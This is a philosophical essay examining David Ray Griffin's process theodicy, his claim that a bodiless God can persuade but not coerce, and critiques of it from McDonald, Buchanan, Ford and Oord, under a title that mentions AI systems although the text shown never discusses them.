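# David Ray Griffin's claim that God cannot coerce, and what it means for AI systems with physical reach

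## Griffin's argument about God and evil

David Ray Griffin (1939–2022) was an American theologian and philosopher of religion who spent much of his career on the problem of evil, the question of how a good and powerful God can exist when the world contains so much cruelty, disease and accident. Philosophers call an answer to this question a theodicy. Griffin argued that God influences everything that happens but can't control any of it, and so nobody can fault God for failing to stop a murder or a tumour. This view of God's power comes from process theology, a school that grew out of the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead and Charles Hartshorne.

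According to the Whitehead Research Project's *David Ray Griffin (1939–2022)*, Griffin began training for the Christian ministry at a college in Oregon, became disenchanted with the conservative theology of his youth, and enrolled at the Claremont School of Theology in California. He first concentrated on Eastern religions there, then took a course on Whitehead from the theologian John Cobb. He was attracted to a middle way between a God who occasionally interrupts nature with a miracle and a God who exerts the same influence on everything, like "a cosmic hydraulic jack". He taught at Claremont from 1973 to 2004 and was also the founding executive director of the Center for Process Studies, according to the Center's *The Passing of David Ray Griffin*. He wrote about many other subjects, including parapsychology and the September 11 attacks, but his theodicy does not depend on that work.

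Griffin worked the argument out over fifteen years. The long version is *God, Power, and Evil* (1976), which starts from the biblical and Greek sources, then goes through the theologians from Augustine to John Hick to show that none of them could solve the problem while they kept God as omnipotent controller, before offering a solution. Kirkus Reviews warned that many readers would find the rigour of the book's logic "intimidatingly computer-like". The short version is his essay *Creation Out of Chaos and the Problem of Evil* (1981), written for *Encountering Evil*, a volume in which five authors defended their own views and criticised one another's. *Evil Revisited* (1991) answers critics of the 1976 book and, according to SUNY Press' page for the book, discusses how his position had changed in between.

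### The problem in seven steps

Textbooks usually state the problem of evil in four steps: if God is all-powerful, God could prevent all evil; if God is all-good, God would want to; evil exists; therefore God lacks the power or the goodness, or both. Griffin thought theologians could answer this version too easily because it doesn't specify what kind of evil is at issue. A defender can say that a good God would not want to prevent every evil, since hardship often leads to something better. Griffin argued that this reply actually denies that evil exists, rather than that a good God would want to prevent it, because a hardship that leaves the world better off overall is only apparently evil.

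So he rewrote the argument, roughly as follows:

1. To count as God, a being must be omnipotent, meaning that its power to bring about what it wills has no essential limit, except perhaps logical impossibility.
2. An omnipotent being could unilaterally bring about a world without genuine evil.
3. To count as God, a being must be morally perfect.
4. A morally perfect being would want a world without genuine evil.
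5. So if God exists, there is no genuine evil.
6. But there is genuine evil.
7. So God does not exist.

Step 5 follows from steps 1 to 4, and step 7 follows from steps 5 and 6. Anyone who wants to keep believing in God therefore has to reject at least one of steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

The word "genuine" rules out a reply that the textbook version allowed. A genuine evil is anything that makes the world worse, all things considered, than it could otherwise have been. In his replies to critics, *Creation Out of Chaos* (1981), Griffin added the term "prima facie evil" for whatever seems evil at first glance. Some prima facie evils turn out to be merely apparent, like the pain of having a broken bone set. Griffin read Augustine, Aquinas and Luther as holding that all of them are merely apparent. He suspected Hick of the same view, because Hick expected a "limitlessly good end-state". If nothing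 could be better than that, Griffin argued, then no evil along the way left the world worse than it could have been. Hick might answer that the same ending with a gentler history would have been better still, but that again raises the question of why God did not choose the gentler history.

Griffin counts as evil both suffering and the absence of a good that could have come about, even when nobody gets hurt. He needs this broader definition because otherwise the safest course for a morally perfect God would have been to bring forth no creature capable of suffering, just as the surest way to avoid having a child who suffers is to have no children.

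Griffin defends step 6 by counting the reality of genuine evil among the "common notions", beliefs that everybody acts on whatever they may say. Hick and Stephen Davis, the volume's editor, objected that plenty of people have denied it. Griffin replied that these people's emotions and conduct show that they believe it, since everyone behaves as if some things have happened that should not have. That seems right about particular events, but it is less clear that such behavior shows a belief in genuine evil as Griffin defines it. A mother's grief over a murdered child shows that she thinks the murder should not have happened, but it need not express any view about the balance of good and evil in the universe as a whole. Still, anyone who rejects step 6 has to say of every atrocity that the world is no worse for it, and few people are comfortable saying that about the Holocaust.

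"Unilaterally" means by one agent's power alone, without the cooperation of whatever that agent acts on. Without this word, step 2 could mean only that God might get a world free of genuine evil if all the creatures happened to cooperate. Nobody could then blame God if they did not, and step 5 would no longer follow. Griffin uses parents as an analogy. It is logically possible for them to raise a perfect child, but people do not blame them for failing to, because children can resist what their parents want.

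The word "essential" in step 1 excludes free-will theism, which also says that God does not control everything. Free-will theists hold that God could control creatures but has chosen to leave them free, so God set the limit and could lift it. In Griffin's sense, a limit on God's power is essential only if it lies in the nature of things and does not depend on God's will. The difference matters for blame because, if God chose the limit, free-will theists have to explain why God chose it and why God does not lift it to prevent evil.

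Griffin accepts that God is morally perfect (step 3), that God would want a world without genuine evil (step 4), and that genuine evil exists (step 6). He rejects omnipotence as step 1 defines it. He was still willing to call God perfect in power, meaning that God has as much power as any one being could have. If "omnipotent" means only that, he can accept step 1 and reject step 2. Either way, the argument fails at the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Theism* connects this with what the 1976 book calls the "omnipotence fallacy", the assumption that an omnipotent being could single-handedly bring about any state of affairs whose description involves no contradiction. A contract is a counterexample, because two parties can agree to terms without contradiction, but neither of them, however powerful, can agree for both.

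In *Process Theodicy and the Concept of Power*, Nelson Pike was surprised that Griffin and Hartshorne wanted to keep the language of greatest possible power. If God's power is limited, the conflict between God and evil goes away, and Pike thought that a return to omnipotence brought it back. Griffin's position was that he and his opponents held different conceptions of perfect power, and that "one cannot reasonably ask for more than the possible". That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on what is possible, and for that Griffin relies on a theory of what the world consists of.

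### Individuals, aggregates and an ordered chaos

In Griffin's theory, the world consists of individuals, which are things with a unity of experience and some power to determine themselves and influence others. Individuals include electrons, atoms, molecules and cells, as well as the minds (Griffin often says "souls") of animals and people. Their power varies enormously. An electron can do little except repeat itself, while a human being can change course in a moment. Many readers will doubt that an electron experiences anything. Griffin does not mean that it is conscious. He supposes that experience at that level must be extremely slight, and he doubts that talk of pain makes sense below the level of the cell. In the 1981 essay he says that he accepts this view but cannot defend it there.

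Griffin classes rocks, chairs, planets and cars as aggregates, which are collections of individuals with no unity of experience and no power of their own to decide. He illustrates this with a crowd, in which each person has experiences but the crowd has none beyond theirs. In *Process Theodicy, Christology, and the Imitatio Dei*, he says that all the creative power in a rock belongs to its molecules, just as all the creative power at a rock concert belongs to the band and the audience. He thinks plants are probably aggregates too, since no single member of a plant seems to coordinate the rest.

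An animal's mind dominates the cells of its body, so the whole animal can respond to its surroundings as a unit. Griffin uses Hartshorne's term "compound individual" for a body organized under one dominant member, and he finds the same pattern on a smaller scale in atoms, molecules and cells. This classification matters because if God acts on the world only by persuading, then God can act directly only on what is able to respond.

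Most Christian theologians have thought that God could overrule all these powers, and Griffin traces their confidence to the doctrine of creation from nothing. If God once existed alone and made everything else out of absolutely nothing, then whatever power creatures have came from God. God could withdraw that power or override it at any time, which Griffin thinks amounts to the same thing. God would also have made the rules by which finite things fit together, and could have made different ones, such as rules under which creatures could enjoy life without being able to suffer.

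Griffin rejects the premise that God once existed alone. In his view, there have always been finite things with some power of their own, and God created the world by ordering a chaos that already existed. God therefore never had all the power and cannot take back power that God never gave. Something other than God must always exist and have at least a trace of power, but it need not be any particular thing. Everything in the present world, from people down to quarks, might never have existed. These things owe their existence to God's long work of coaxing order out of disorder, which had to go step by step, with atoms before molecules and molecules before cells.

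Griffin thought the Bible left room for the view that God did not create the world from nothing. A footnote in the Revised Standard Version gives a reading of Genesis 1:1 in which the earth was already "without form and void" when God began to create. The only clear biblical statement of creation from nothing, he says, is in 2 Maccabees, which Jews and Protestants leave out of their Bibles. Griffin (2000), in *Traditional Free Will Theodicy and Process Theodicy*, reports a scholarly consensus that the doctrine developed only near the end of the second century. He also concedes that most of the explicit passages about God's omnipotence favour his opponents, and concludes that counting verses will not settle either question.

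Giving up creation from nothing removes one reason for thinking that God can override creatures, but it does not prove that God cannot. A power that nobody gave you can still lose to a greater one, as when a wrestler is pinned by a stronger opponent. Griffin noted that some theologians would grant that creatures have power even in relation to God and still say that God could overpower them. He rules this out by defining "inherent" power to include the point that God cannot totally control how a creature determines itself. This further claim rests on the process idea of what an individual is, on which a thing that contributed nothing to what it became would not be an individual.

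Rem Edwards, himself a process thinker, challenges Griffin on the same point. In *Conflicting Process Theodicies*, Edwards (2019) quotes Griffin's later admission that in the first instant of a universe, close to absolute chaos, God's influence could have had "quasi-coercive effects". Edwards asks why Griffin doesn't go further and accept that God can create from nothing. Griffin can reply that the "quasi" matters, since almost complete control is still incomplete. But the admission suggests that for the simplest things, under the right conditions, the self-determination he insists on may make almost no practical difference.

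Griffin still holds God responsible for evil in one sense, because there would be no agony or crime if God had not drawn the world on towards living cells and then thinking creatures. But he denies that God is "indictable", his word for blameworthy. He thinks that God never settles alone what creatures do, and that a world too simple to contain serious evils would have contained nothing of much value either. He adds that God suffers every pain that any creature suffers, and so has shared the risk.

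### A hypothesis among rivals

Griffin presents all of this as a hypothesis, to be judged like any other by its consistency, its fit with the relevant facts and its power to illuminate them. He insists that creation from nothing is a speculation too. He also thinks a theodicy should make belief in God more probable than the alternatives, including atheism, rather than show only that God and evil could coexist.

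Griffin's favourite test case is evolution. If God's power has no essential limit, and human beings are the point of creation, it is hard to see why God took billions of years to create them, with so much pain along the way. If God can only persuade, and can produce complex creatures only through simpler ones, a long and wasteful history is roughly what we would expect. This gives Griffin an advantage over the opponents he has in mind, but not over an atheist, who expects the same history without any God.

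Davis wanted an argument for the central hypothesis, that every individual has some power to resist God. Griffin replied by appealing to the burden of proof. He argued that every individual we know of seems to have some power, and that all the contributors agreed that at least some creatures can go against God's will. Nobody has experienced a world of totally controlled things, so nobody knows that such a world is possible. In his view, he is only guessing that things have to be the way they are, while his critics are speculating about worlds no one has seen. This reply has some force, but less than Griffin gives it, because the world would look the same if God had freely decided to give every creature power, and nobody has ever observed an electron going against God's will.

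Edwards thinks Griffin's most serious reason is based on the existence of evil. A God who could create from nothing could step in at any moment to protect any creature from harm. God evidently does not step in, so God must lack the power to do so. This inference works only for someone who already believes that God exists and is good. For such a person it is strong, because they would otherwise have to find a good reason why a God who could have stepped in did not.

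Griffin's theodicy conflates two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that no individual, including God, can wholly control another. Griffin bases this on the power he finds in everything from electrons to human minds. But it does not explain why God lets a bullet fly on or a mine roof fall, since a bullet has no power of its own to resist with. For such cases Griffin needs the second claim, that God has no body with which to move things. Griffin (1991), in *Why God Cannot Coerce*, an excerpt from *Evil Revisited*, argues that people use their own bodies to push other bodies around, while God, present everywhere, "does not have a localized body". A critic could accept that no one ever wholly controls a mind and still doubt that lacking a body would prevent God from stopping a bullet. An agent that can push things physically can appeal only to the first claim,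 because the second depends on having no body.

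## The carried child and why coercion takes a body

In three pages of *Evil Revisited*, Griffin argues, mostly through everyday examples, that God cannot move things by force. He first separates two senses of "coercion". In the ordinary sense, coercing people means restricting by force or threat what they can do, against their wishes, and the line between coercion and persuasion is a matter of degree. Griffin follows Whitehead in using both words in a metaphysical sense, which concerns only whether the thing affected contributes anything to the result. In this sense the distinction is absolute. A cause coerces a thing only if the thing contributes nothing, and persuades it if the thing contributes something, "whether a lot or only an iota".

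### Four examples

The simplest example is a billiard ball that rolls when a cue ball, a cue stick or a player's hand strikes it. Griffin counts this as coercion because the ball and whatever strikes it are both aggregates, and the ball has no unity of experience with which to respond.

A father picks up his young daughter and carries her out of a room against her will. Griffin holds that nothing can coerce an individual, and the girl is an individual. But she also has a body, which her father can move much as he could move a sack of flour. He coerces her body, while her mind remains free to object. If he wants her to walk out by her own decision, he has to persuade her. McDonald (1995), in *Towards a Contemporary Theodicy*, discusses the similar case of a parent who puts a protesting child to bed, and points out that most people, probably including the child, would call this coercion, which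 it is in the ordinary sense of the word.

In the example of the starving person, a body acts on a mind. Even extreme hunger does not determine what people will do when food appears, because they can choose to starve. Griffin concludes that an aggregate, such as a body, cannot coerce an individual, such as a mind. Since hunger obviously influences people, it has to count as persuasion, odd as that sounds. A hunger strike shows that hunger need not determine what someone does, but it doesn't show that the same is true of every bodily state. A hard enough blow to the head stops a person from choosing at all. Griffin could answer that the blow interrupts the mind's activity without dictating any of its choices.

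Moving one's own hand may look like an individual coercing an aggregate, but Griffin classes the mind's influence on its body as persuasion because that influence varies and has limits. Injury, drugs, alcohol and tiredness all weaken it, and some people are better coordinated than others. The limits are clearer outside the muscles. Griffin thinks the mind can help to cause or heal an ulcer, but nobody can simply order an ulcer to close. In billiards, then, the player's mind persuades the hand, which coerces the ball.

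The evidence about tiredness and injury is weaker than Griffin suggests. A car with worn brakes also responds badly to its driver, and Griffin does not think the car decides anything. He thinks the hand is different because it consists of living cells, each an individual with a little power of its own. Someone who doubts that cells have such power will see the hand as only a mechanism that sometimes works poorly.

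### The argument in steps

Put together, the examples give Griffin this argument:

1. To coerce something is to cause an effect in it completely, so that it contributes nothing.
2. Every individual has some power to determine itself, and an aggregate has none. So causes can coerce only aggregates, including people's bodies when something treats them as mere bodies.
3. Only an aggregate can coerce an aggregate. An individual who wants to move one by force needs a body to do it with.
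4. People can do this because each of them has a body in a particular place, between the mind and the rest of the world.
5. God is an individual who is present everywhere, and so God has no localized body.
6. So God cannot coerce anything.

The premise that individuals always have some power rules out coercing people's minds but, as the carried child shows, not their bodies. So it can't explain why God does not carry a child out of a burning house. To explain that, as with rocks and bullets, Griffin has to rely on God's lack of a localized body. On his own theory a falling rock does not determine itself, so he is too quick to write that, once we give up the idea of a coercive God, we can understand the world's evils as resulting from "the self-determining activities of the creatures".

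The claim that only aggregates can coerce aggregates also needs more support than the billiard example provides. A cue and a ball are both made of molecules, which Griffin thinks are individuals that can only persuade one another. A huge number of small persuasions must therefore add up to coercion of the ball. Perhaps this happens because the molecules' slight variations cancel out and the ball as a whole can't decide anything. But then God might be able to do what the cue does, since God influences every molecule directly. To rule this out, Griffin needs to say that God's influence on a molecule is much weaker than a push from a neighboring molecule, or different in kind.

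### Persuasion at gunpoint

Griffin's definition has the strange result that a robber with a gun persuades his victim. Buchanan explains why in *Why Can’t God Do More?*, citing the same part of *Evil Revisited*. The victim can still resist, run, call for help or beg for mercy. These may be terrible options, but the victim exercises self-determination in choosing among them, which is enough to make the robber's influence persuasion in the metaphysical sense. In the ordinary sense, the robbery is a clear case of coercion, and philosophers use it as one, for example in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*.

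Griffin is free to give "coercion" a technical meaning, but then his claim that God only persuades does not by itself imply that God is gentle or never threatens anyone. According to McDonald, Griffin thought that coercion in the ordinary sense always depends on a threat of physical force, so a God without a body could not coerce in that sense either. McDonald finds a counterexample in a case that the philosopher David Basinger had put to Griffin. A blackmailer threatens to tell a woman's husband about her affair unless she pays him ten thousand dollars. He needs only information and a way to pass it on, not violence. Griffin replied that the woman still makes up her own mind, which is true but does not show that threats require a body. He could have said more simply that a good God would not want to blackmail anyone.

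The definition also leaves open how strong persuasion can be. Buchanan quotes Griffin's suggestion that God's persuasion is sometimes compulsive, meaning "insistent and difficult to ignore". Influence that succeeded 999 times in a thousand would still be persuasion as long as the creature contributed something each time. So a God who can only persuade might still get almost everything God wanted, and Griffin has to explain why God's persuasion so often fails. For human beings, he can point to their unusual power to go their own way, but that explanation is much less convincing for electrons, which have almost no such power.

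Other process thinkers defined coercion differently. In *The Lure of God*, a study of the Bible from a process point of view, Ford defines it as "any restriction upon the range of real possibility which would otherwise be available". For Ford, a limit is coercive only if it narrows the options that a person would normally have. Gravity and logic limit what people can do, but they also give people a world in which to act, and nobody feels coerced by being unable to fly. Ford admits that we can't make this definition precise, because it compares the actual situation with one that never existed.

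On this definition the robber does coerce his victim. Ford describes threats as a separate form of coercion, which leaves people's options open but attaches such bad consequences to some that people stop seriously considering those options. He adds that promises of reward can have a similar effect, because people then choose an action for the reward rather than on its merits. If that is right, a good deal of traditional preaching about heaven and hell is coercive. Ford also says that influence must leave its effect partly undetermined to count as persuasion, but that this is not enough, whereas Griffin thinks it is.

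Ford's definition is closer to what people usually object to in coercion, and it helps explain what it means for God to respect creatures. Griffin's definition suits his aim of showing that God could not have prevented evil by acting alone. For that, he needs to know whether one agent can ever settle an outcome without help. A threat does not settle an outcome, since the victim may refuse.

Hartshorne had another reason for contrasting persuasion with coercion. He thought God's influence on creatures was as great as any influence could be, and that creatures escape total control because nothing could totally control a free being. Human governments enforce laws by punishing people who break them, whereas God, he thought, makes the laws of nature so attractive to creatures that they follow them. He was even willing to call this influence irresistible, and he considered coercion a poor substitute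 for it. But if God's persuasion is irresistible, it is hard to see what the word "persuasion" adds beyond praise for the method.

A 1979 article, *Does a Persuasive God Coerce?*, argues that Hartshorne's God seems somewhat coercive, since God imposes natural laws that limit what creatures are free to do. One answer comes from Ford, who does not count natural laws as coercive when they make action possible. Griffin can answer that a creature keeps its self-determination as long as the laws leave it any freedom. Neither answer explains why a God who can get every electron in the universe to obey the same laws could not get the molecules of one falling stone to move a little to the left.

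### The universe as God's body

Griffin writes that insofar as God has a body, it is the whole universe, including our own souls and bodies. Hartshorne held the same view, and Open Horizons' *Charles Hartshorne and Thomas Oord* explains it by comparing creatures to the cells of a living body. Our cells have some creativity of their own, and so do we as cells in the body of God. The obvious objection is that if the universe is God's body, God should be able to move a stone as easily as a person lifts an arm.

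Griffin has already said that lifting an arm is persuasion, so comparing God's action on the world to a mind's action on its body gives God no coercive power. He adds that people move other things by pressing their bodies against them, as a hand pushes a ball, but that there is no body between God and the world that God could use this way. In his account, God is related to a stone as a mind is related to its own body.

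This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why God's persuasion should be so much less effective than ours. When healthy people decide to raise an arm, the arm goes up. If God could persuade stones that reliably, it would hardly matter that it didn't count as coercion.

The best explanation available to Griffin is that the link between a mind and its muscles is special. He describes it as an especially intimate relation that took billions of years to evolve. Nerves carry people's intentions to their muscles, but people have no such control over most of what happens inside their bodies. A woman can raise her hand at will but can't stop a cell in it from dividing. No nerves connect God's mind to stones, so God's influence on them may be more like our influence on an ulcer.

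That is a reasonable reply, though it makes God's inability depend on how the universe happens to have developed. Griffin thinks God spent billions of years coaxing atoms, cells and animals into existence, and that some of the resulting bodies respond very well to their own minds. Why did God not also coax the universe into responding better to God? Griffin might say that only something small and local can have the kind of unity an animal has, but he would need an argument for that.

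### Using someone else's body

A God without a body might still send someone who has one. Much of what religious people call God's help works like this, as when a stranger pulls a swimmer out of a river and the swimmer thanks God. Griffin's theory allows this. But the stranger is an individual with the power to walk past, so God has to persuade the stranger first. God can't rescue the swimmer unilaterally this way, and can't do it at all when no one is on the riverbank.

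McDonald thinks that angels make Griffin's point about the body irrelevant. In the Bible, an angel opens a prison's locks to free the apostles, although neither God nor the angel has a physical body. If such beings exist and are always willing to help, they would almost never refuse God, so it would matter little that God had to ask. McDonald argues that Griffin needs to say whether he believes in angels, especially since he accepted that a human soul might survive without its body.

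McDonald wondered whether Griffin's writing about demonic power implied a belief in angels. But in *Why Demonic Power Exists*, Griffin (1993) uses "the demonic" to mean the accumulated influence of destructive human habits, institutions and beliefs, not an individual being, and he calls the biblical picture of Satan mythical. This does not strictly exclude good angels, but it shows that he was unwilling to add invisible persons to his theory merely because the Bible mentions them. Without angels, the only agents with bodies are ordinary creatures, who often refuse to act or are somewhere else.

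To make a body for the occasion, God would have to persuade a great many molecules and cells to assemble and then to keep doing what God wanted. If they formed a true compound individual, it would have a dominant member of its own, and God would again have to rely on persuading that member.

McDonald's other suggestion is harder to dismiss, because it needs no body. He retells the story of a woman on a flight to Honolulu who was about to unbuckle her seat belt when a loud voice told her to fasten it tighter. Minutes later, part of the fuselage tore away just in front of her. Whether or not this happened, a hearer could ignore such a voice, so it would count as persuasion even on Griffin's definition. McDonald asks why God does not speak up like this more often. Griffin believed that God influences people's thoughts, and might prevent an affair by making someone feel guilty. He could reply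 that how clearly people notice this influence depends partly on them. In his theory, most of what influences a mind never reaches consciousness, and God can't decide alone what does.

### Moving things with the mind

A more serious difficulty comes from Griffin's own work on parapsychology. He believed in psychokinesis, the supposed ability to move or change objects by thought alone. He knew that most scientists and philosophers did not accept parapsychology as a science, but he thought the evidence was good. If he was right, human minds can sometimes move objects without using their bodies, and it is no longer clear why God would need a body to do so.

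Griffin (1993), in *Parapsychology and Philosophy*, gives an account of psychokinesis that partly avoids the problem. He says that moving a matchstick by thought would be much more like trying to heal one's own ulcer than like pushing the matchstick. The mind sends a kind of suggestion to the molecules. They may shut it out or fail to respond, and even if they respond, their physical behavior may not change. The matchstick moves only if most of its molecules comply. The whole process would be persuasion, and Griffin thinks this would explain why such experiments usually fail.

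But he also accepts reports that do not fit this account, in which things suddenly bend or break, objects fly through the air, and a scale drops as if someone had put a 70-pound weight on it. He thinks "persuasion" seems a less suitable word for these cases. A very powerful mind might transmit something like physical energy across a distance, and would then produce the effect "almost unilaterally", with very little cooperation from the object. The word "almost" preserves his definition, but for practical purposes this would be a mind pushing an object without using a body.

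Griffin then estimates that the human mind is at least ten billion times as powerful as a single brain cell. He assumes that the mind and the brain influence each other about equally, and that the brain has at least ten billion cells. By similar reasoning, the mind would be billions of billions of times as powerful as a subatomic particle. His assumption of equal influence is only a guess. But if human minds have this much power and can occasionally use it to throw things across a room, we would expect God to be able to do far more.

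Buchanan, who is sympathetic to process theology, presses this point. Process thinkers believe that every momentary event begins with what Whitehead called the initial aim, an influence from God toward the best outcome possible for that event. On this view, God is already in touch with every atom at every moment. Buchanan asks why God could not use this contact to line up the atoms of an object and avert an accident. He notes that such an act would still count as persuasion.

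Griffin answers that human minds are "localized centers of creative power" and the divine mind is not. In *Evil Revisited*, people could move things because they had bodies, but now having a location seems to be enough, at least for an exceptional mind. It is also unclear why being everywhere should be a disadvantage. Griffin says that influence at a distance is usually weak compared with physical influence, but a God who is everywhere is not at a distance from anything. As Buchanan points out, if God can adjust the initial aim to the circumstances of each event, being everywhere does not stop God from acting differently in different places.

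Buchanan suggests three possibilities of his own that would each help explain why God doesn't intervene more. God's aims may be general, so that God encourages kindness or beauty without aiming at a particular result. The moments of God's experience may be much longer than those of atoms or people, too long for God to adjust every aim in time. Or the universe, with its billions of galaxies, may be too complicated for detailed attention to every event. These explanations would leave God much less closely involved with each creature than process theologians usually say, and none of them has anything to do with bodies.

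Griffin's safest reply would be that God's influence consists only of possibilities and preferences and never includes anything like physical energy. God would then be unable to move objects directly, which Griffin thinks exceptional human minds can do through psychokinesis. But he would need to explain why a human mind can have a power that God lacks, when the mind doesn't use its body in these cases either. His theodicy would be easier to defend if he rejected psychokinesis, because he would then have no reliable observations suggesting that minds can move objects without bodies.

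### Oord's bodiless God

Thomas Jay Oord, a philosopher and theologian, has made the argument from the body much more widely known. In *The Most Neglected Issue in Explanations of Evil*, he says that God is an omnipresent spirit who cannot step between two people in a fight or cover a bomb before it goes off. People may deserve blame for not using their bodies to prevent such harms, but God does not, because God lacks a body of that kind. Open Horizons' *God as Interpoint* quotes Oord as saying that God has "no legs, no mouth, no wings, no fins, no teeth".

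Oord is more cautious than Griffin about calling the universe God's body. His *A Bodiless God Can't Prevent Evil* says that people who cooperate with God become God's "representational hands and feet", but that they do not literally become God's body and are not divine. But *A Response to Oord* (2023), a critical review from the Francis Asbury Society, quotes him as saying that God has "material and mental facets". If God has a material side, Oord needs to explain why God cannot use it to move anything. Presumably he would answer, as Griffin does, that the material side is not localized.

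Oord differs from Griffin mainly on why God cannot control creatures. Griffin's reason is that no individual could exist without some power of its own, while Oord's is God's love. As The Christian Century explains his view, God's unchanging nature is love, and love does not take total control of others, so God can no more control them than tell a lie. Unlike free-will theists, Oord does not regard this as a choice that God could reverse. He still agrees with Griffin about the result, and in *The Divine Spirit as Causal and Personal* he describes God as a cause that is never sufficient to produce an effect alone.

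Simon Kittle objects to both parts of this in *Amipotence and the Nature of Agency*. He denies that love is inconsistent with unilateral control, and that there can be agency without such control. The carried child supports him on love, at least for control of the body. If a father carries his daughter out of the room because the curtains are on fire, nobody thinks he has stopped loving her. Oord can say that the father has controlled only her body, and that God would do the same if God had arms. But then he needs the argument from the body as much as Griffin does. Love can't explain why God fails to catch a falling rock, since the rock has no freedom to respect and a loving God would want to catch it.

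The argument from the body is hard to reconcile with Oord's belief in miracles. He accepts the resurrection of Jesus but insists that creatures contribute to every miracle. According to C4ORT's *Is the Amipotent God the World-Soul?*, this means that God had to persuade the billions of tiny subjects in Jesus' body to come together again, and could not be sure that they would. If God can do that without hands, having no hands does not always prevent God from moving matter. Oord can reply that God tries just as hard in every case and that matter only occasionally cooperates. But he would then be excusing God because molecules usually refuse, rather than because God has no body, and it is hard to believe that the molecules in a rock refuse God.

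## Harms God could not stop, from bullets to hurricanes

If a rock's molecules do not refuse God, there must be another reason God can't stop the rock. Griffin gives one in his 1981 essay, which addresses questions people ask after a particular death, such as why God did not stop the bullet or keep the mine from caving in. His answer depends on whether a simple individual, a human being or an aggregate caused the harm. He leaves out most animals to keep the discussion short.

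### Particles, cells and people

Simple individuals, such as electrons, atoms and molecules, have very little power to determine themselves and very few options. Griffin thinks God can draw an individual only toward what is really possible for it, so God cannot get a chipmunk to write a symphony. An electron never strays far from what God wants of it, but God can get it to do something very different only over a very long time. Griffin ranks living cells somewhat higher, but thinks they are still capable of far less novelty than people.

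In one of Griffin's examples, people have absorbed radioactive material, and God cannot steer the alpha, beta and gamma particles out of their bodies in time to prevent lasting damage. Physics gives only a probability that an unstable atom will decay in the next minute, and Griffin (2001), in *Is the Universe Designed?*, treats this kind of indeterminacy as a sign that particles partly determine themselves. If they do, God might be able to persuade an atom to delay its decay until it has left the body. Doctors who give patients radioactive drugs rely on the same half-life that physicists measure in a laboratory. That fits Griffin's view that atoms change their behavior too slowly to help anyone in an emergency, but it fits equally well with the view that God has no influence on atoms at all.

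Griffin also says that God cannot lure cancer cells into leaving the body. This is easy to accept for a grown tumour, but harder for the single damaged cell it grew from. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, so luring one to do so would not be like luring a chipmunk to write a symphony. Griffin could answer that cancers often disable this mechanism, and that God may have succeeded unnoticed with countless other damaged cells, though nobody could check the second claim.

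Human beings can change much faster. God can present them with one new aim after another, and a traveller may suddenly decide to stop and help the victim of a crime. But people can also refuse these aims and stray much further from God's will than an electron can. Griffin points out that people discovered E = mc² relatively soon after learning to write, and that they could use this knowledge to destroy the world.

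### Bullets, timbers and storms

Griffin's examples of aggregates include a bullet on its way to a man's heart, an overloaded timber in a mine shaft and a hurricane. God can get people to cross the street by persuading their minds, but a bullet has no mind, and neither does a hurricane, which Griffin describes as an aggregate of molecules. God also has no body with which to block the bullet or prop up the mine roof. But the miners have minds, so God could still try to make them uneasy enough to leave.

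Griffin draws a threefold conclusion:

1. Things that cannot deviate much from God's will are also things that God cannot influence very quickly.
2. Things that God can influence quickly can deviate drastically from God's will.
3. God cannot directly influence things that can do nothing on their own.

If Griffin is right, God has no quick and reliable way to intervene in an emergency. Atoms respond to God's persuasion reliably but slowly, people can respond quickly but don't always do so, and God can't persuade a bullet at all.

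The word "directly" in the third conclusion leaves a gap, because a bullet is made of atoms, which God can influence. Buchanan's question of why God can't persuade them all at once therefore still applies. In a short reply to him, Oord says that a God who could do more to prevent evil but didn't would be culpable, and that he believes God always does as much as possible. This explains what a good God would do, but not why God can't persuade the atoms to change course.

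Conservation of momentum would partly explain why God could not divert a bullet, since its atoms cannot all swerve together unless something outside the bullet pushes them. Griffin thinks of the laws of nature as long-standing habits, so he could say that God would have to get the atoms to break one of the oldest. But the air could push the bullet. Suppose an eight-gram handgun bullet takes a twentieth of a second to reach a man twenty metres away. If the air pressed about a tenth less hard on one side of the bullet throughout its flight, the bullet would drift about twenty centimetres, perhaps enough to miss his heart. No law of nature forbids this, but it is fantastically unlikely, because the motions of an enormous number of air molecules would have to be skewed in the same direction by chance.

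A small influence becomes more dependable when it acts on a large number of molecules, even though God would have more individuals to win over. A casino with a slight advantage on every bet is almost certain to profit over a million bets, and God could be just as confident about the bullet if each molecule leaned slightly God's way. So Griffin has to say that, within a twentieth of a second, God's influence on air molecules is far too weak to change the pressure by a tenth. He can say this because he thinks simple individuals change very slowly. But then the man dies because molecules respond too slowly. The bullet's lack of a mind hardly matters, so the third conclusion adds much less to the first than it seems to.

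### Small deviations over billions of years

Griffin has explained why God cannot stop a cancer or a hurricane that already exists, but he also needs to explain why a good God created a world that contains them. He answers that creatures of every kind have some power to deviate from God's will. An atom or a cell can deviate only slightly at any one moment, but over billions of years these deviations can add up to a world far from the one God aimed at. So, Griffin argues, we need not think that cancer, polio, tornadoes and earthquakes exist because God wanted them.

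Griffin thinks free-will theism has no comparable account. He calls its explanation of evil a "hybrid free-will defense" because in it God gives freedom to only some creatures, usually human beings and perhaps angels. If germs have no freedom, they can do only what God made them to do. Griffin considers two responses to this problem. Augustine held that nothing below the human level ever causes genuine evil, which is hard to believe of droughts and cancer. Others blame Satan, but they then have to explain why God lets Satan make the world worse.

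In *The Problem of Evil in Process Theism and Classical Free Will Theism*, Hasker (2000) defends free-will theism by extending freedom to the rest of nature. Physics suggests that natural processes are not fully determined, and animals seem to act spontaneously. If God generally refrains from controlling such processes, free-will theists need not say that God directly decreed the AIDS virus.

Griffin replies that this evidence concerns the wrong kind of freedom. Even if earlier events do not settle what an atom does next, God might still settle it, and many theologians since Augustine have believed something like this. He also asks why God would give freedom to a virus. Human freedom makes virtue possible, but a virus can't develop virtues, so giving it freedom only makes the world more dangerous. This second point is a good one, but it shows only that free-will theists need to explain why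 God would give a virus freedom, not that they can't. Hasker suggests a possible reason elsewhere in his article, which is that God may have wanted a rich natural order that could run without constant interference.

Griffin's claim that tiny deviations add up is partly a mathematical one, so an invented example can test it. Suppose that history consists of a million steps, and that each step loses one millionth of whatever remains of the ideal. At the end, the fraction left is

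(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

About 37% of the ideal is left, so Griffin is right that tiny losses can do great damage. If each step were instead equally likely to raise or lower the world's value by one millionth, most of the changes would cancel out, and the world would typically end up within about a tenth of one percent of where it began. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure the world's distance from an ideal.

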